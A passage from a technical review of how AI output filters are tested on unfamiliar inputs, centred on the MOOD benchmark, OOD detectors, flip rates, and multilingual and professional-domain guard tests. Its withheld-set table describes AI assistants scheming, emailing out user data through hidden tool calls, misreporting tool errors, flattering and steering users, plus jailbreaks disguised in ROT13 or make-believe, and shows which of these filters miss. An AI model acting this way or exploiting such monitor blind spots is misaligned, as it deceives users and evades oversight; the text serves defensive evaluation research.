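The standard radar test uses images very similar to the training data. In the setup that *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) describes, the test vehicles have the same serial numbers as the training vehicles, so the classifier sees the same individual vehicles from an angle two degrees lower. This resembles testing an activity classifier on another recording of a person it trained on. Changing the angle by 13° or 28° makes the test harder, and a researcher can plot accuracy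 against the size of the change.

MSTAR also includes images of confusers, which are vehicles outside the target list. They are needed because a classifier that must choose one of ten types will mislabel every other vehicle, however accurate it is on the ten. The tester therefore lets the classifier output "none of these" when its score is low. If it labels 30 of 200 confuser images as targets, its false-alarm rate on confusers is 15%. The tester reports this rate alongside the share of real targets it recognises.

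Results are comparable only if everyone uses the same list of test conditions. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, reports that researchers have added so many versions of the standard and extended conditions that the published methods can't be compared directly. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) alone uses nine conditions, including changes to the scene and partly hidden vehicles.

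### Applying these practices to output filters

The developer of a filter could publish a similar list of conditions. The standard condition might be English answers of up to 1,000 words from one generator, on the categories of harm in the training data. Each extended condition would change one item, such as the generator or the length. Developers who keep their training data secret could still publish this list, because it would not reveal any examples. An outside tester could use it to check whether Swahili medical advice, for instance, was new to the filter. Attackers could also use it to find inputs the filter was not trained on, so a developer might share the most sensitive parts only with trusted testers.

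Reporting by kind needs little adaptation for output filters. At a single threshold, the developer would report the false-positive rate, along with the recall and number of test items for each kind of harm. The kinds must be fixed before the test, because merging them can hide a failure. If the tester in the earlier example combined the kind with a 40% miss rate and another of the same size with a 1% miss rate, the combined miss rate would be 20.5%. Kinds of harm are harder to define than fake-finger materials such as latex, which laboratories can check. Two laboratories could reasonably disagree about whether instructions for guns and for explosives are one kind of harm or two.

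The test should also include harmful and harmless items outside the developer's list. To get harmful ones, a developer can leave a whole kind of harm out of training. In radar recognition, "none of these" is the right answer for an unlisted vehicle, but an output on an unlisted subject is often harmless, so the test needs harmless items too.

Changes in physical conditions are easier to measure and isolate than most changes in text. A researcher can measure a change of viewing angle in degrees and keep the vehicle the same. A tester can count the words in an answer, but there is no agreed scale for how far fraud is from self-harm, and a change of subject usually changes other features of the text too.

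The labels are also more certain in the physical tests. Whether a finger is live or a replica doesn't depend on a policy, and a truck viewed at 45° is still correctly labeled a truck. The correct label for a text depends on the policy and on what the text means in context.

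## Withholding kinds of harm from a filter's training

The organisers of a fingerprint test can leave a material out of the training data and then measure how many fakes made of it get through. Feng and colleagues did the same with kinds of harm in MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the benchmark that includes the 500 harmless Swahili conversations. They tested their own filters on seven kinds of failure that are absent from the restricted training data.

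### The training data and the withheld sets

The training prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from Anthropic. Each filter starts as a pretrained language model from Google's Gemma 2 or Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Feng and colleagues add a final layer that outputs the probability that a conversation is unsafe, then fine-tune the model on the labelled conversations. The filter reads the prompt and the response together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

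| Withheld set | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The user disguises a harmful request and the assistant complies | A request in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, for help sabotaging an airliner's navigation |
| Missing tools | The assistant misuses software tools or misreports their results | It announces that a playlist is ready after the tool returned an error |
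| Hidden tool calls | The assistant secretly uses a tool for something the user didn't ask for | It emails out the user's data while checking whether 17 is prime |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with a security hole | A web page whose database query an attacker can rewrite |
| Scheming | The response contains reasoning about a concealed harmful aim | It plans to get an angry driver to go for a walk on the roadside |
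| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user far beyond encouragement | It praises the user's insight for asking whether to skip checking spark plugs |
| Controlling | The assistant subtly steers the user into self-defeating behaviour | It suggests exaggerating and making a scene to return a purchase without a receipt |

In the jailbreak set, the prompt is the unfamiliar part. To count as a jailbreak, it has to encode the request, bury it in irrelevant material or present it as make-believe. The response can still look familiar. The answer to the ROT13 request, for example, is an ordinary numbered list. In the scheming, sycophancy and controlling sets, the example prompts are everyday remarks and questions, and only the response is unusual. In the two tool sets, both are unusual, because the conversation opens with a list of available tools and the assistant then deceives the user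 about them. In *PROOD*, Tint criticises existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs because they typically analyse only the prompt, and proposes one that analyses the prompt and response together.

Feng and colleagues also checked that the withheld harms were absent from the training data. They described the distinguishing property of each test set to a language model and asked it which conversations had that property. It found the property in 93% to 100% of the conversations in each test set. In the filters' training data, 7.8% of conversations matched controlling, 2.9% matched jailbreaks, and at most 1.4% matched each of the other sets. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the judging model. They may be right, but the filter does best on controlling, the set with the most matches, which is what we would expect if some of the overlap were real. They also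 compared the lengths and reading levels of the conversations, which overlapped too much for either to identify a test set.

The audit doesn't measure how unfamiliar the rest of each conversation is. The description of insecure code requires both a request for code and a vulnerable answer, so we can't infer from the 0.6% match rate how much safe code the filter trained on. If it trained on very little, both programming and the vulnerability are unfamiliar to it.

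An audit by description could also miss near-copies of individual test items, which could be found by comparing their words with those of the training items. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) compares prompts this way in three public datasets. It divides the number of distinct words two prompts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and records each test prompt's closest match in the training data. For 10.2% of the test prompts in one dataset, AEGIS 2.0, the closest match in another, WildGuardMix, scored at least 0.9. A developer who trained on WildGuardMix and tested on AEGIS 2.0 would therefore be testing partly on near-copies of training prompts.

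A few of MOOD's test items are mislabeled. The sycophancy set includes an answer about a parmesan puff recipe that contains no flattery, and the jailbreak set includes sensible advice on disputing a credit card charge. A perfect filter would let both through. Judging by the audit, such items are too rare to affect the results much.

### Recall on familiar and withheld harm

Feng and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that 1% of harmless conversations from the familiar source score above it. They then measured recall on familiar harm and on each withheld set. The table gives results for the 9-billion-parameter filter they use in their main experiments and for the largest filter from each family.

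| Test set | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 92.6% | 88.6% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 84.7% | 86.3% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 42.0% | 24.8% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean of the seven withheld sets | 31.3% | 32.9% | 28.5% |

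Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8% for the 9B filter, but that average includes the familiar set. Mean recall over the seven withheld sets is 31.3%, about a third of the recall on familiar harm.

The results behind the mean vary widely by kind of harm. The filter catches controlling responses almost as well as familiar harm, perhaps because many of them contain plainly bad advice like that in its training data. It catches almost nothing on the tool sets and insecure code. Feng and colleagues trained six filters, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and each caught less than 0.1% of the insecure code.

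Larger filters did somewhat better overall. In the Gemma family, mean recall on the withheld sets rose from 21.4% with 2 billion parameters to 31.3% with 9 billion, but only to 32.9% with 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest Gemma model was poorly tuned, because they used the same training settings for every size.

A 1% false-positive rate is also a lenient limit. Anthropic set its exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. When Feng and colleagues halved the rate to 0.5%, the 9B filter's published average fell from 38.8% to 33.7%.

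Other experiments show that the loss depends heavily on which category is withheld. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* reports much better results for a small prompt filter trained without four risk topics. The filter did about as well as before on three of them, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright, was only 62.2%. Withholding a topic from a prompt filter is probably a milder test than MOOD's, because a request for help with an unfamiliar crime still resembles a request for help with a familiar one. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) withholds one type of jailbreak at a time, and the classifier again recognized some missing types better than others. Part of this variation arose because withholding a common type also leaves the classifier with fewer training examples.

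*ProGuard* (2025), which describes a filter for text and images, tests instead whether a filter can detect that a harm falls outside the categories in its policy. The test removes a random half of those categories, and the filter must decide whether each unsafe item belongs to one that remains. Most of the filters tested did poorly. A filter that can't do this may still block the item, but it can't alert its operator that a new kind of harm has appeared.

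### Whether more varied training data helps

Deployed filters train on many more kinds of harm than MOOD's restricted dataset contains, and this variety might teach them a more general idea of harm. A developer could test this by adding six of the withheld sets to the training data and measuring recall on the seventh, but recall might rise only because one of the six resembles the seventh. For example, training on hidden tool calls raised the 9B filter's recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

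Feng and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by comparing two ways of using the same extra data:

- In the union setting, they train a separate filter for each extra set, on the original data plus that set alone. A conversation from the seventh set counts as caught if any of the six filters catches it.
- In the all-but-one setting, they train a single filter on the original data plus all six extra sets.

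Both settings benefit when one extra set resembles the test set. So if a single filter trained on everything catches clearly more than the six specialists combined, the extra gain should come from the variety of its training data.

| Test set | Original data only | Union of six filters | All-but-one filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
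| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Mean | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

Variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls on this model. The two settings gave similar results on most other sets, but the single filter did worse on jailbreaks. Only the benefit for scheming appeared in all six models. With the largest Qwen model, the single filter's recall on missing tools was 7.3%, compared with 27.8% for the six specialists. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

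However, the comparison probably understates the benefit of variety. Each of the six specialists is allowed to block 1% of harmless conversations, so together they can block between 1% and 6%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. The single filter has to match them while blocking only 1%. A fairer test would raise the specialists' thresholds until the six together also blocked 1%.

The table also shows that adding six sets raised mean recall on the seventh by about 20 points. The gain may come from variety or from a chance resemblance between sets. The reason matters little to an operator, except that nobody can count on the next harm resembling one already in the data.

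### Adding a score for unfamiliarity

Feng and colleagues propose adding an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to the filter. The detector scores how much a conversation differs from the training data, whether or not the conversation is harmful. They tested two main kinds of detector.

The perplexity detector is a language model fine-tuned to predict the harmless training conversations, including both the user's and the assistant's words. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, its standard form is

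PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Because the formula averages over the whole text, it picks up mild strangeness throughout better than a short burst of strangeness. Suppose a text has 200 tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If 190 tokens had a probability of 1/2 and ten had 1/1,000, it is only 2.7. In MOOD, perplexity raised recall on sycophancy, where flattering words run through the response, from 49.9% to 58.6%. On the tool sets, where only a few tokens give the deception away, recall fell to 0.1%.

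The Mahalanobis detector uses the filter's own activations. Feng and colleagues record the last layer's activations at the final token of each harmless training conversation, and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The score of a new conversation with activations a is its Mahalanobis distance from that mean:

D(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

With a single activation, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With many, it gives more weight to deviations in directions where harmless conversations vary little. If one activation has a standard deviation of 10 and an unrelated one has a standard deviation of 1, a deviation of 10 counts as a distance of 1 in the first and 10 in the second.

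They then add the detector's score to the filter's:

S(x) = S_filter(x) + λ × S_OOD(x)

The weight λ converts between scales, since Mahalanobis distances here are typically 50 to 100 and the filter's raw scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that does not lower recall on familiar harm at a 1% false-positive rate. This tuning avoids oracle selection because it doesn't use the withheld sets. To combine the two detectors, they average the normalised scores.

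The next table gives the 9B filter's mean recall over the seven withheld sets and the share of harmless Swahili conversations that each version blocks.

| Version | Recall on withheld harm | Harmless Swahili blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of five filters | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Filter + a model's stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| Filter + perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
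| Filter + Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Filter + both detectors | 39.2% | 97.8% |

With both detectors, the published average rises from 38.8% to 45.7%, and the mean over the withheld sets from 31.3% to 39.2%. Jailbreaks account for more than two-fifths of the improvement, rising from 46.3% to 70.0%. Scheming rises from 37.1% to 51.4%. The three hardest sets barely change, and none reaches 3%.

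Feng and colleagues trained an ensemble of five filters and took the highest of their five scores, hoping that at least one filter would give a high score to an unfamiliar harm. This failed because the five filters agreed closely, so the ensemble behaved much like one filter. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of some harmless conversations, so the threshold has to rise too.

For the stated-uncertainty version, they asked an instruction-following model how certain it was that a conversation complied with a written set of rules. They also had such a model grade compliance directly, from 0 to 100, without a trained filter. The grades caught only 50.1% of familiar harm with the 9B model and none with the other five. The 9B model occasionally gave very bad grades to harmless conversations, so the threshold had to be extreme. With the other five, probably more than 1% of harmless conversations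 shared the worst grade, so no threshold was usable.

Part of the Mahalanobis detector's gain may come from choosing its design after seeing the test results. Feng and colleagues compared six versions, which took activations from either the fine-tuned filter or the original model and combined them over tokens in three ways. They adopted the version with the highest recall on the test sets, at a published average of 44.8%. There is a sensible reason to prefer this version, because fine-tuning trains the filter to collect the relevant information at the last token. But the other five reached only 39.3% to 40.6%, barely above the filter alone, so the detector would have added little if one of them had been chosen in advance.

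The gain also depends on the model and the threshold. With Gemma 2 27B, the two detectors together raised mean recall on the withheld sets by only 0.4 points. At a 0.5% false-positive rate, they raised the 9B filter's published average by 1.8 points, compared with 6.9 at 1%. (The appendix with the 0.5% results gives slightly lower figures at 1% than the main results do, so this comparison is rough.)

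Feng and colleagues report that adding OOD detection can improve a filter more than making it 20 times larger. In the Qwen family, the 1.5B filter with both detectors has a published average of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32B filter alone. The claim does not hold for Gemma, where the best combination on the 2B model reaches 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the 27B filter alone.

Entries from other teams would help settle how reliable these gains are. As of 23 May 2026, the public *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* had nine entries, all dated 18 May and all for the paper's own methods on Gemma 2 9B. Some of its figures differ from the paper's. Recall on missing tools with Mahalanobis distance is 17.4% on the leaderboard and 2.7% in the paper, and the higher figure is enough to put Mahalanobis distance alone ahead of the combination of both detectors. The overall score includes familiar harm, as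 the paper's average does, although the page describes it as a mean over unfamiliar harmful sets. The Swahili column is empty, so the leaderboard doesn't show that the top-ranked method blocks nearly every harmless conversation in that language.

### False alarms on harmless unfamiliar text

The Swahili result follows from how the scores are added. In an invented example, λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 3. A familiar harmless conversation with a filter score of −4 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 2 and passes. A Swahili conversation has a filter score of −6, which means the filter is even more confident that it is harmless, but its distance of 95 raises the total to 3.5, and the system blocks it. The rule for choosing λ makes this more likely because it gives unfamiliarity as much weight as the familiar data allow, and those data cannot show how often unfamiliar text is wrongly blocked.

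Suppose 1% of a million harmless outputs are in a language the detector wasn't trained on. At the rates reported in MOOD, the system would block 9,840 of those 10,000 outputs and 9,900 of the other 990,000, so 1% of the traffic would cause about half of all false alarms.

Feng and colleagues reduced false alarms on Swahili by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data the Mahalanobis detector uses. The share of the Swahili test set that it blocked fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on harm stayed the same. They argue that developers can easily remove false alarms of this kind once they have verified that the inputs are harmless. But someone first has to notice each new kind of harmless input and collect examples of it, and 7.6% is still several times the intended rate.

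MOOD contains no harmful Swahili, so the remedy's effect on it is also unclear. The 20 examples may have taught the detector that Swahili is normal, which would make harmful Swahili look more normal too. Without harmful examples, the plain filter's lack of false alarms also doesn't show that it understood the conversations, because it may give a low score to anything in Swahili. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) makes this plausible. It measured the internal signal that goes with refusing a request. For harmful prompts in Swahili, Twi, Hausa and Amharic, the signal was mostly less than 10% as strong as in English. The measurements were made on generators, but Feng and colleagues built their filters from the same general kind of model.

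Unfamiliar but harmless inputs also cause false alarms in other detectors. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examines JailDAM, a detector for models that read both images and text. JailDAM learns to compress and reconstruct features of harmless inputs, and flags new inputs that it reconstructs badly. Its scores separated attacks well from harmless inputs like those it had trained on. But the scores for harmless questions about medical images, which it had not trained on, overlapped almost completely with those for attacks.

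A test can miss this weakness if all its harmless items are familiar. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) go further than Feng and colleagues by treating safety as OOD detection. Their detector learns from about 40,000 English examples, all harmless. It converts each text to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning), compares these with their nearest neighbours among the harmless examples, and flags unusual texts. When set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in the OffensEval dataset, it wrongly flags 2.0% of harmless items, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a trained filter.

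In these comparisons, however, the harmful items come from the named benchmark and the harmless ones from held-out data of the kind the detector was trained on. The detector could therefore succeed by telling a social media post from an instruction to a chatbot, much as Fomin's probes could recognise a dataset. Harmful requests can also look typical, and the detector's results are much weaker on BeaverTails, where catching 95% of the harmful items meant flagging 78% or 88% of the harmless ones, depending on the version.

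The claim that the detector works in more than 14 languages has the same problem. One version's AUROC is between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages of one test, but if the harmless items are in English, a detector that flagged all non-English text would also do very well in the other 13. Ganguly and colleagues use embeddings designed to place translations close together, so their detector may handle harmless Japanese better than MOOD's detector handled Swahili. Testing this would require harmless items in each language.

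They do include one test for false alarms, OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones. At 95% recall, the two main versions of their detector wrongly flagged 22% and 25% of the harmless prompts, while the older OOD methods they adapted flagged 69% to 98%. A small version of Llama Guard flagged 15%. Among the older OOD methods, ten-year-old ideas did no better than newer ones.

 Among the adapted methods, OpenMax from 2016 and AdaScale from 2025 both flagged 98%.

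False alarms on unfamiliar text also lower recall when an operator raises the threshold to limit them. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a guard whose harmless training examples were all safe requests containing a word associated with harm. Because its training data included no ordinary harmless text, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts a score near 1. The threshold had to rise to 0.9995 to let these prompts through, which reduced recall to 40%. Adding ordinary harmless text to the training data restored the guard's performance.

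Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, suggest that OOD detectors in image recognition should look for inputs the deployed model is likely to get wrong, rather than for one particular cause of novelty. By that standard, MOOD's detector should have flagged all of the insecure code and none of the 500 Swahili conversations, all of which the filter classified correctly. An operator can also limit the damage from mistaken flags by sending unfamiliar conversations to a larger model or a person instead of blocking them.

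### How far the results apply to deployed filters

MOOD withholds its seven harms only from fine-tuning. The pretraining text for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, the underlying models, must have included flattery, Swahili and discussions of insecure database queries. This makes the failures more striking, because the filters missed all the insecure code even though the pretraining text probably contained many warnings about the same flaw. The successes are harder to interpret, since the filter may have recognised some jailbreaks from pretraining. Deployed filters built on pretrained models have the same advantage, so the design is realistic in this respect, but it can't show how a filter would handle a harm that is also new to the underlying model.

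The filters in MOOD may also be smaller and more narrowly trained than a large company's. The all-but-one results suggest that a filter with broader training would catch more, and Feng and colleagues expect larger models to do better. Neither broader training nor a larger model helped much with insecure code, where the best result from any model with any extra data was 10.2%. The figures for individual sets are unstable. Qwen2.5 7B caught 19.1% of the scheming responses, while the smaller 1.5B model caught 35.8%. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little, but the drop from about 90% on familiar harm to about 30% on withheld harm is far too large to be explained by this kind of noise.

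Testing a single language gives little evidence about how filters, especially OOD detectors, handle harmless but unfamiliar inputs. MOOD has no harmless conversations with tool calls, visible reasoning or code to compare with the harmful ones. A detector could improve its recall on scheming by flagging every response with visible reasoning, and the benchmark results would not show the false positives. Pairing each withheld set with harmless conversations in the same format would reveal them.

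Some of the sets test for things that content filters aren't usually meant to catch. A filter trained on offensive or dangerous answers wouldn't be expected to flag a false report about a playlist, and other software normally checks code for security holes. The near-zero recall on these sets may reflect how the training labels defined harm more than a failure to generalise. The results for hidden tool calls hint at this. The model that graded conversations against written rules caught 14.7% and the trained filter caught 2.8%, although the trained filter was far better on familiar harm.

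Excluding the two tool sets and insecure code from the average raises the 9B filter's mean recall on withheld harm from 31.3% to 54.0%. The remaining four sets are closer to what an operator would expect a content filter to block, but the filter still misses an average of 46% of the harm in them, compared with 9% of familiar harm.

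## Test sets for unfamiliar subjects, languages and wording

MOOD's withheld sets differ from the training data in several ways at once. For example, the conversations with hidden tool calls contain an unfamiliar harm in an unfamiliar format, so a tester can't tell from low recall which of the two caused the filter to fail. Testers can separate such effects by changing one property of the test items at a time.

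### Paired changes and the flip rate

To measure the effect of one property, the tester

1. chooses the property, such as the language of an answer;
2. rewrites each test item so that this property changes and the correct label stays the same;
3. asks people to label the rewritten items without seeing the original labels, and drops any item whose label has changed;
4. runs the filter on both versions at the same threshold and compares the two decisions.

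The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the decisions differ:

flip rate = pairs with different decisions / all pairs

Suppose a tester translates ten harmful answers from English into Polish and gets these results:

| | Polish version blocked | Polish version passed |
|---|---|---|
| English version blocked | 5 | 3 |
| English version passed | 1 | 1 |

The filter's decision changes on 3 + 1 = 4 of the 10 pairs, so the flip rate is 40%. Recall falls by only 20 points, from 8 out of 10 to 6 out of 10, because the one answer that the filter caught only in Polish offsets one of the three that it caught only in English. A tester who used a separate set of answers for each language could measure the drop in recall but not the flip rate.

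Ten pairs are too few to show that translation lowers recall. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, four flips would split 3 to 1 or 4 to 0, in either direction, 62.5% of the time. With 100 pairs and 40 flips, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time.

A filter that passes everything has a flip rate of zero, so the tester should also report recall on both versions. The tester should calculate the flip rate separately for harmless pairs, where a flip can create a false alarm.

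If a language model checks the labels in step 3, its errors could easily hide the effect of a change in wording or be mistaken for it. When Nandwana and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human experts, GPT-4o caught 90.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless items.

### The same answer in another style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) followed most of this procedure. They took 100 answers from language models, half of them harmful, and used another model to rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. New human labels, made without access to the original labels, matched the originals on 99% to 100% of the rewritten answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each of four classifiers missed.

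| Classifier | Original | Bulleted list | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench-Llama | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Bulleted lists made almost no difference. HarmBench-Llama missed 6 of the 50 harmful answers in their original form and 18 when they were written as stories. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6. Those numbers are small, but the increase is still a warning because WildGuard was the most accurate of the four filters on the original answers. Eiras and colleagues publish only totals, not the decisions on each pair, so the exact flip rate is unknown. For HarmBench-Llama on the harmful stories, it is at least 24%, because at least 12 of the 50 decisions changed.

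Stories also lowered the false-positive rates of the three classifiers that missed more harmful items. HarmBench-Llama's rate fell from 22% to 14%, ShieldGemma's from 10% to 4% and WildGuard's from 12% to 6%. These classifiers seem to give lower harm scores to anything told as a story, so a lower threshold might recover some of the missed items. Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate instead rose from 12% to 18%.

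The rewriting model probably changed more than the style. A story uses different words from the original answer and may be longer, and the rewriting model is now the author of every answer. To isolate the effect of style, a tester could have the same model paraphrase each answer in its original style as a control. If the paraphrases caused as many flips as the stories, the change of author would be a more likely cause than the change of style.

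### Translated and native text

Most multilingual tests apply the same procedure to language. The test set of *PolyGuard* (2025) has 29,000 items in 17 languages, with separate labels for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. It combines natural conversations in many languages with human-verified machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English dataset.

Translations need checking because a bad one can remove the harm. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) includes a five-point scale for rating translations. A translation rated 3 still has recognisable harmful intent but may have lost some nuance. One rated 2 may have lost part of the harmful request, so a filter that passes it may be right. Keeping only translations rated 4 or 5 would exclude most translations that have lost the harm, but it might also exclude the languages that machines translate worst,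 which are often the ones where a filter most needs testing.

The harmless items need translating too, or a filter could get a perfect score by blocking everything in the new language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a prompt filter, translates each harmful item and its harmless counterpart into 46 languages. It holds out part of the data in every language, from 10% for languages with plenty of text to 70% for those with the least.

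Reporting accuracy alone can hide a filter's poor performance in languages other than English. *SingGuard* (2026) compares filters on multilingual prompts and finds that several flag too little text in these languages. Their precision is high and their accuracy looks good, but their recall falls sharply. *SingGuard* therefore reports precision and recall alongside accuracy, and scores responses separately from prompts.

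The multilingual filter from Lenin and colleagues has an F1 of 83.1% on PolyGuard's response labels, five points above the best competitor, a version of Qwen3Guard. However, they trained it on about a million conversations from PolyGuard's own training set, which also includes translations of WildGuardMix. The test is therefore close to in-distribution for this filter, and some of the five-point lead may come from familiarity with the source.

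Filters may also become familiar with machine-translated text. Qwen3Guard's developers claim support for 119 languages, but according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the multilingual data behind such filters come largely from machine translation of English safety data. A machine-translated test set therefore measures how well the filter classifies translated English, and it contains few insults, scams or political references that exist only in the other language. The paper also cites a study of 28 languages in which language models struggled to recognise harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions.

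Some newer tests are built for particular languages. *PL-Guard* (2025) is a manually annotated Polish benchmark, and *BabelSafe* (2026) derives its test items from regional AI regulations in their original languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) has prompt and response labels in ten Indian languages, with a section on culturally specific harms. It also tests its filter on six languages absent from the fine-tuning data, including Dogri, Konkani and Sanskrit. This test is milder than it may seem, because these three usually share a script with Hindi and Marathi, which are in the training data.

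Native text is more realistic but makes failures harder to explain. If a filter misses a Polish insult, the cause could be the language or the cultural knowledge needed to recognize it. To find out which, the tester can translate native Polish items into English. If the filter catches only the English version, the cause is the language. If it misses both, it probably lacks the cultural knowledge or uses a definition of harm that doesn't cover the insult. Concept shift also complicates tests based on regional law, because the same answer can be illegal in one country and legal in another.

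### Finance, medicine and law

The paired procedure doesn't work well for changes of subject. A tester can translate advice on hiding money from auditors into Polish, but can't turn it into a medical answer and keep the same harm. Tests of new subjects therefore usually compare groups of items instead of pairs.

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a test for finance, medicine and law built around technical terms. For example, a "haircut" in finance is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk, so a request for ways to obscure large haircuts is a request for help with deception. A filter that recognises only the everyday meaning could easily pass it. Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 such terms from Wikipedia, used GPT-4o to write harmful prompts about them, and used other models to write answers and refusals. Three language models labelled each item with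 a category of harm or as "unharmful", and the team kept only items for which at least two labels matched.

The table shows F1 on responses, with the average over five public response benchmarks for comparison.

| Guard model | Finance | Medicine | Law | All three | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 96.7% | 86.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 78.5% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 91.8% | 78.0% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 65.3% |
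| Llama Guard 3 | 87.6% | 81.9% | 80.4% | 84.2% | 66.8% |
| WildGuard | 82.4% | 62.8% | 83.1% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama Guard | 58.8% | 23.7% | 44.8% | 46.5% | 57.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 1.3% | 20.7% | 9.8% | 9.3% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 33.4% |

Two of the general filters, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis Guard, scored higher on specialised subjects than on the public benchmarks, although the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable because F1 also depends on the mix of items. WildGuard led both filters by at least 12 points on the public benchmarks but trailed both on the specialised subjects, so a developer who used the public results to choose among the three for a bank would have chosen the wrong one.

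The scores near zero probably reflect differences in policy more than vocabulary. ExpGuard covers 13 types of harm, including fraud and unqualified professional advice, while ShieldGemma's policy covers only four. Some of the labels are also debatable. One answer labelled harmful explains how to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds, which isn't always illegal, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge.

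Experts checked only the finance labels. They were co-authors with banking experience, and they agreed almost perfectly with the models' labels on responses (κ = 0.98). Choi and colleagues take this as support for the medical and legal labels too, which is an extrapolation. Errors in the medical labels could account for some of the lower scores in medicine.

Choi and colleagues also retrained ExpGuard without its specialised data. F1 fell from 93.3% to 85.3% on the specialised prompts, but only from 92.7% to 92.0% on the responses. The training data on finance, medicine and law therefore accounts for almost none of ExpGuard's 15-point lead over WildGuard on responses.

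The paired procedure could still isolate the effect of jargon. A tester could replace each technical term with a plain description, ask a specialist to confirm that the harm is unchanged, and count how often the filter's decision changes. If the filter blocked a request to hide "risk-based reductions in an asset's value" but passed the same request worded with "haircuts", the jargon would have caused the miss.

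### Rules from eight professional settings

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *GuardSet-X* from written rules instead of terms. They extracted over 1,000 safety rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including social media, human resources, finance, law, code generation and cybersecurity. Language models with little or no safety training then wrote items that break each rule. For each harmful item, a model also wrote a harmless one on the same topic with the opposite intent. The set has more than 100,000 statements, requests and conversations.

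Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models and published the F1 and recall for each domain. The test items were built in pairs, which suggests that harmful and harmless items are equally common. If so, the false-positive rates can be calculated from F1 and recall. Each cell gives recall, then the implied false-positive rate.

| Guard model | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
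| Llama Guard 2 | 83%, 74% | 87%, 92% | 36%, 5% | 86%, 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61%, 47% | 66%, 67% | 29%, 20% | 76%, 6% |
| WildGuard | 77%, 1% | 64%, 3% | 50%, 33% | 86%, 29% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86%, 4% | 74%, 11% | 55%, 17% | 90%, 22% |

Llama Guard 2 performs well on cybersecurity. On law, it has the highest recall of all 19 models, but it apparently flags harmless items more often than harmful ones. It seems to react to the subject, perhaps because the items mention forged documents or fabricated evidence whether or not anyone intends to use them.

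Every filter had difficulty with code, where the highest recall was 56.1%, from Aegis Guard Defensive. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 performed at about chance level in every domain. For example, it flagged 44% of the harmful items about private messaging and an implied 45% of the harmless ones.

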